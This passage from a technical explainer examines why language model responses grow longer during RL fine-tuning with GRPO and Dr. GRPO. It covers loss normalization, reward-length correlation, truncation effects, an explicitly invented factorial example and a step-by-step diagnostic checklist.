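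The comparison shows that incorrect responses can contribute to length growth, but it doesn't test whether dividing by response length causes this, since neither version changed the scaling. The paper's formula for the fine-tuning method's gradient doesn't divide by response length. If the code follows that formula, something else lengthened the incorrect answers in that run.

The models' unequal accuracy also complicates the comparison. The model trained on both kinds of response solved 65.9% of test puzzles, while the model trained only on correct ones solved 53.6%. The more accurate model's mistakes probably came from harder puzzles, which may need longer attempts. Comparing the models only on puzzles that both failed would have reduced this problem.

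Mu and colleagues changed the scaling. They computed GRPO's advantages for all responses, then removed either the correct or the incorrect ones before updating DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They repeated both runs with Dr. GRPO. But they compared accuracy rather than length, so the evidence about length is indirect. A model that writes longer responses should usually lose more accuracy when its token limit falls from 32,768 to 8,192. The table shows that loss in percentage points.

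| Responses used in training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, incorrect only | 5.26 | 4.76 |
| GRPO, correct only | 3.75 | 2.41 |
| Dr. GRPO, incorrect only | 4.90 | 4.24 |
| Dr. GRPO, correct only | 3.70 | 2.56 |

Under both losses, accuracy fell more for the model trained on incorrect responses, which suggests that it wrote longer responses even without the division. The gap between the two kinds of training was slightly smaller under Dr. GRPO, at 1.2 points instead of 1.5 on AIME and 1.7 instead of 2.4 on AMC. This fits the idea that the division adds to the difference, but the change is too small to be convincing. When Mu and colleagues repeated an AIME evaluation of another model four times, with 64 attempts per problem each time, the averages still differed by up to 0.8 points.

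### Other differences between training runs

Changing the loss often changes the effective learning rate too, as with Dr. GRPO. When runs are compared at equal steps, a loss that only slows learning can therefore appear to limit response growth. The Adam optimizer can't fully correct for the change in learning rate when the gradient's scale shifts between batches, as it does under constant normalization when some batches have much longer responses than others.

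One remedy is to compare the runs at equal reward, but this would hide part of a loss's effect on length if that loss speeds up learning by making responses longer. Plotting length against both steps and reward makes this problem easier to see.

Truncation can hide a difference in how quickly responses grow. Li and colleagues repeated their fully corrected run with group-relative advantages in place of generalized advantage estimation. Mean length rose by 33.4% in one run and 33.6% in the other, but by the end 97% of responses in both runs reached the 5,120-token cap, so neither mean could rise much further. Over 90% of responses were truncated from step 150 with group-relative advantages, but only from step 231 with generalized advantage estimation, so the choice did affect how quickly responses grew, at least in these single runs.

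A change in the number of truncated responses can also make mean and median length move in opposite directions. Yin and colleagues found that training on chat prompts with the reward model reduced mean length on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, from 1,444 to 1,062 tokens, but raised the median from 613 to 970. The share of responses that reached the 4,096-token limit fell from about a quarter to 1.4%.

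Mean length can also hide opposite changes in correct and incorrect responses. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct and average 1,000 tokens, while the incorrect ones average 2,000. After training, 70% are correct and average 900 tokens, while the incorrect ones average 2,900. The overall mean is 1,500 tokens both times, even though incorrect responses are 45% longer after training.

Repeated runs are rare because they are expensive. Yin and colleagues trained only one of their configurations with a second random seed. Without repeats, a moderate difference in length may be due to chance.

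### Crossing the reward with the loss

Changing two factors that may affect length one at a time can miss how they interact. Dr. GRPO removes two divisions, so testing every combination of keeping or removing each one would take four runs.

The same design can separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the loss. It would use one reward that is uncorrelated with response length within each prompt and another that favours longer responses. For each reward, one model would be trained with a sequence-mean loss and another with constant normalization. The numbers below are invented, for a model whose responses are 1,000 tokens long at the start of training.

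| Final mean length | Constant normalization | Sequence-mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Length-neutral reward | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Length-correlated reward | 1,200 | 1,600 |

Switching to the sequence-mean loss adds 100 tokens under the neutral reward and 400 under the correlated one. The average, 250 tokens, is the main effect of the loss. Switching to the correlated reward adds 200 tokens with constant normalization and 500 with the sequence-mean loss, so the main effect of the reward is 350 tokens.

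If the two effects added up, using both the correlated reward and the sequence-mean loss would give 1,300 tokens. The actual figure is 1,600, so the interaction between them adds 300 tokens that neither change produces alone. This could happen in practice if a reward that favours length makes response lengths vary more, because dividing by length then has a larger effect.

The interaction makes it impossible to say what percentage of the 600-token growth came from the loss. Correcting the loss would remove 400 tokens (67% of the growth) if it were done first, but only 100 (17%) if correcting the reward had already removed 500. Using the main effects attributes 42% of the growth to the loss and 58% to the reward, but only because this method assigns half of the interaction to each.

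A length cap would distort the result. If the software truncated responses at 1,250 tokens, the 1,600-token mean would fall to 1,250 or less. If the other three means stayed the same, the interaction would then appear to be −50 tokens or lower, as though the two causes partly offset each other.

An interaction also takes more runs to estimate than a main effect. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 60 tokens, one run per cell gives the main effects a standard error of 60 tokens and the interaction a standard error of 120. Four runs per cell would halve both errors.

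Experimenters need to recheck the neutral reward as the policy changes, as with the length corrections that Lamparth and colleagues studied. Otherwise the cells may no longer match their labels.

### Finding the cause when responses keep growing

A developer whose model is writing longer and longer responses can start with checks that need no further training:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and compare several saved checkpoints on it. Track the mean, the median, the truncation rate, and the lengths of correct and incorrect responses. If the mean rises but the median does not, a small group of very long responses is probably responsible.
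2. For each training prompt, sample several responses from each checkpoint and compute the covariance between length and reward. If it is usually positive, the reward probably contributes to the growth. If it is near zero or negative while length keeps rising, the optimizer is the more likely cause. Include hard prompts, because growth on easy ones may spread from updates on hard ones.
3. If the covariance is positive, find out whether the extra text is useful. Read some of the longest responses and score a sample with a judge that played no part in training. Repeated answers suggest that the reward needs repair, whereas better solutions may justify the length.
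4. Inspect the training code. Check how it averages the loss, handles truncated responses and estimates the KL penalty. If it uses PPO, compare the value network's predictions with actual rewards. If it clips updates, count how often this happens to correct and incorrect responses.
5. Return to a checkpoint from before the growth began and train from there with one optimizer setting changed. Keep the reward and prompts the same, match the size of the updates as closely as possible, and repeat each run with at least one other seed.
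6. From the same checkpoint, restore the original optimizer and change only the reward's dependence on length. If this and the optimizer change each reduce growth, train with both changes to measure the interaction.
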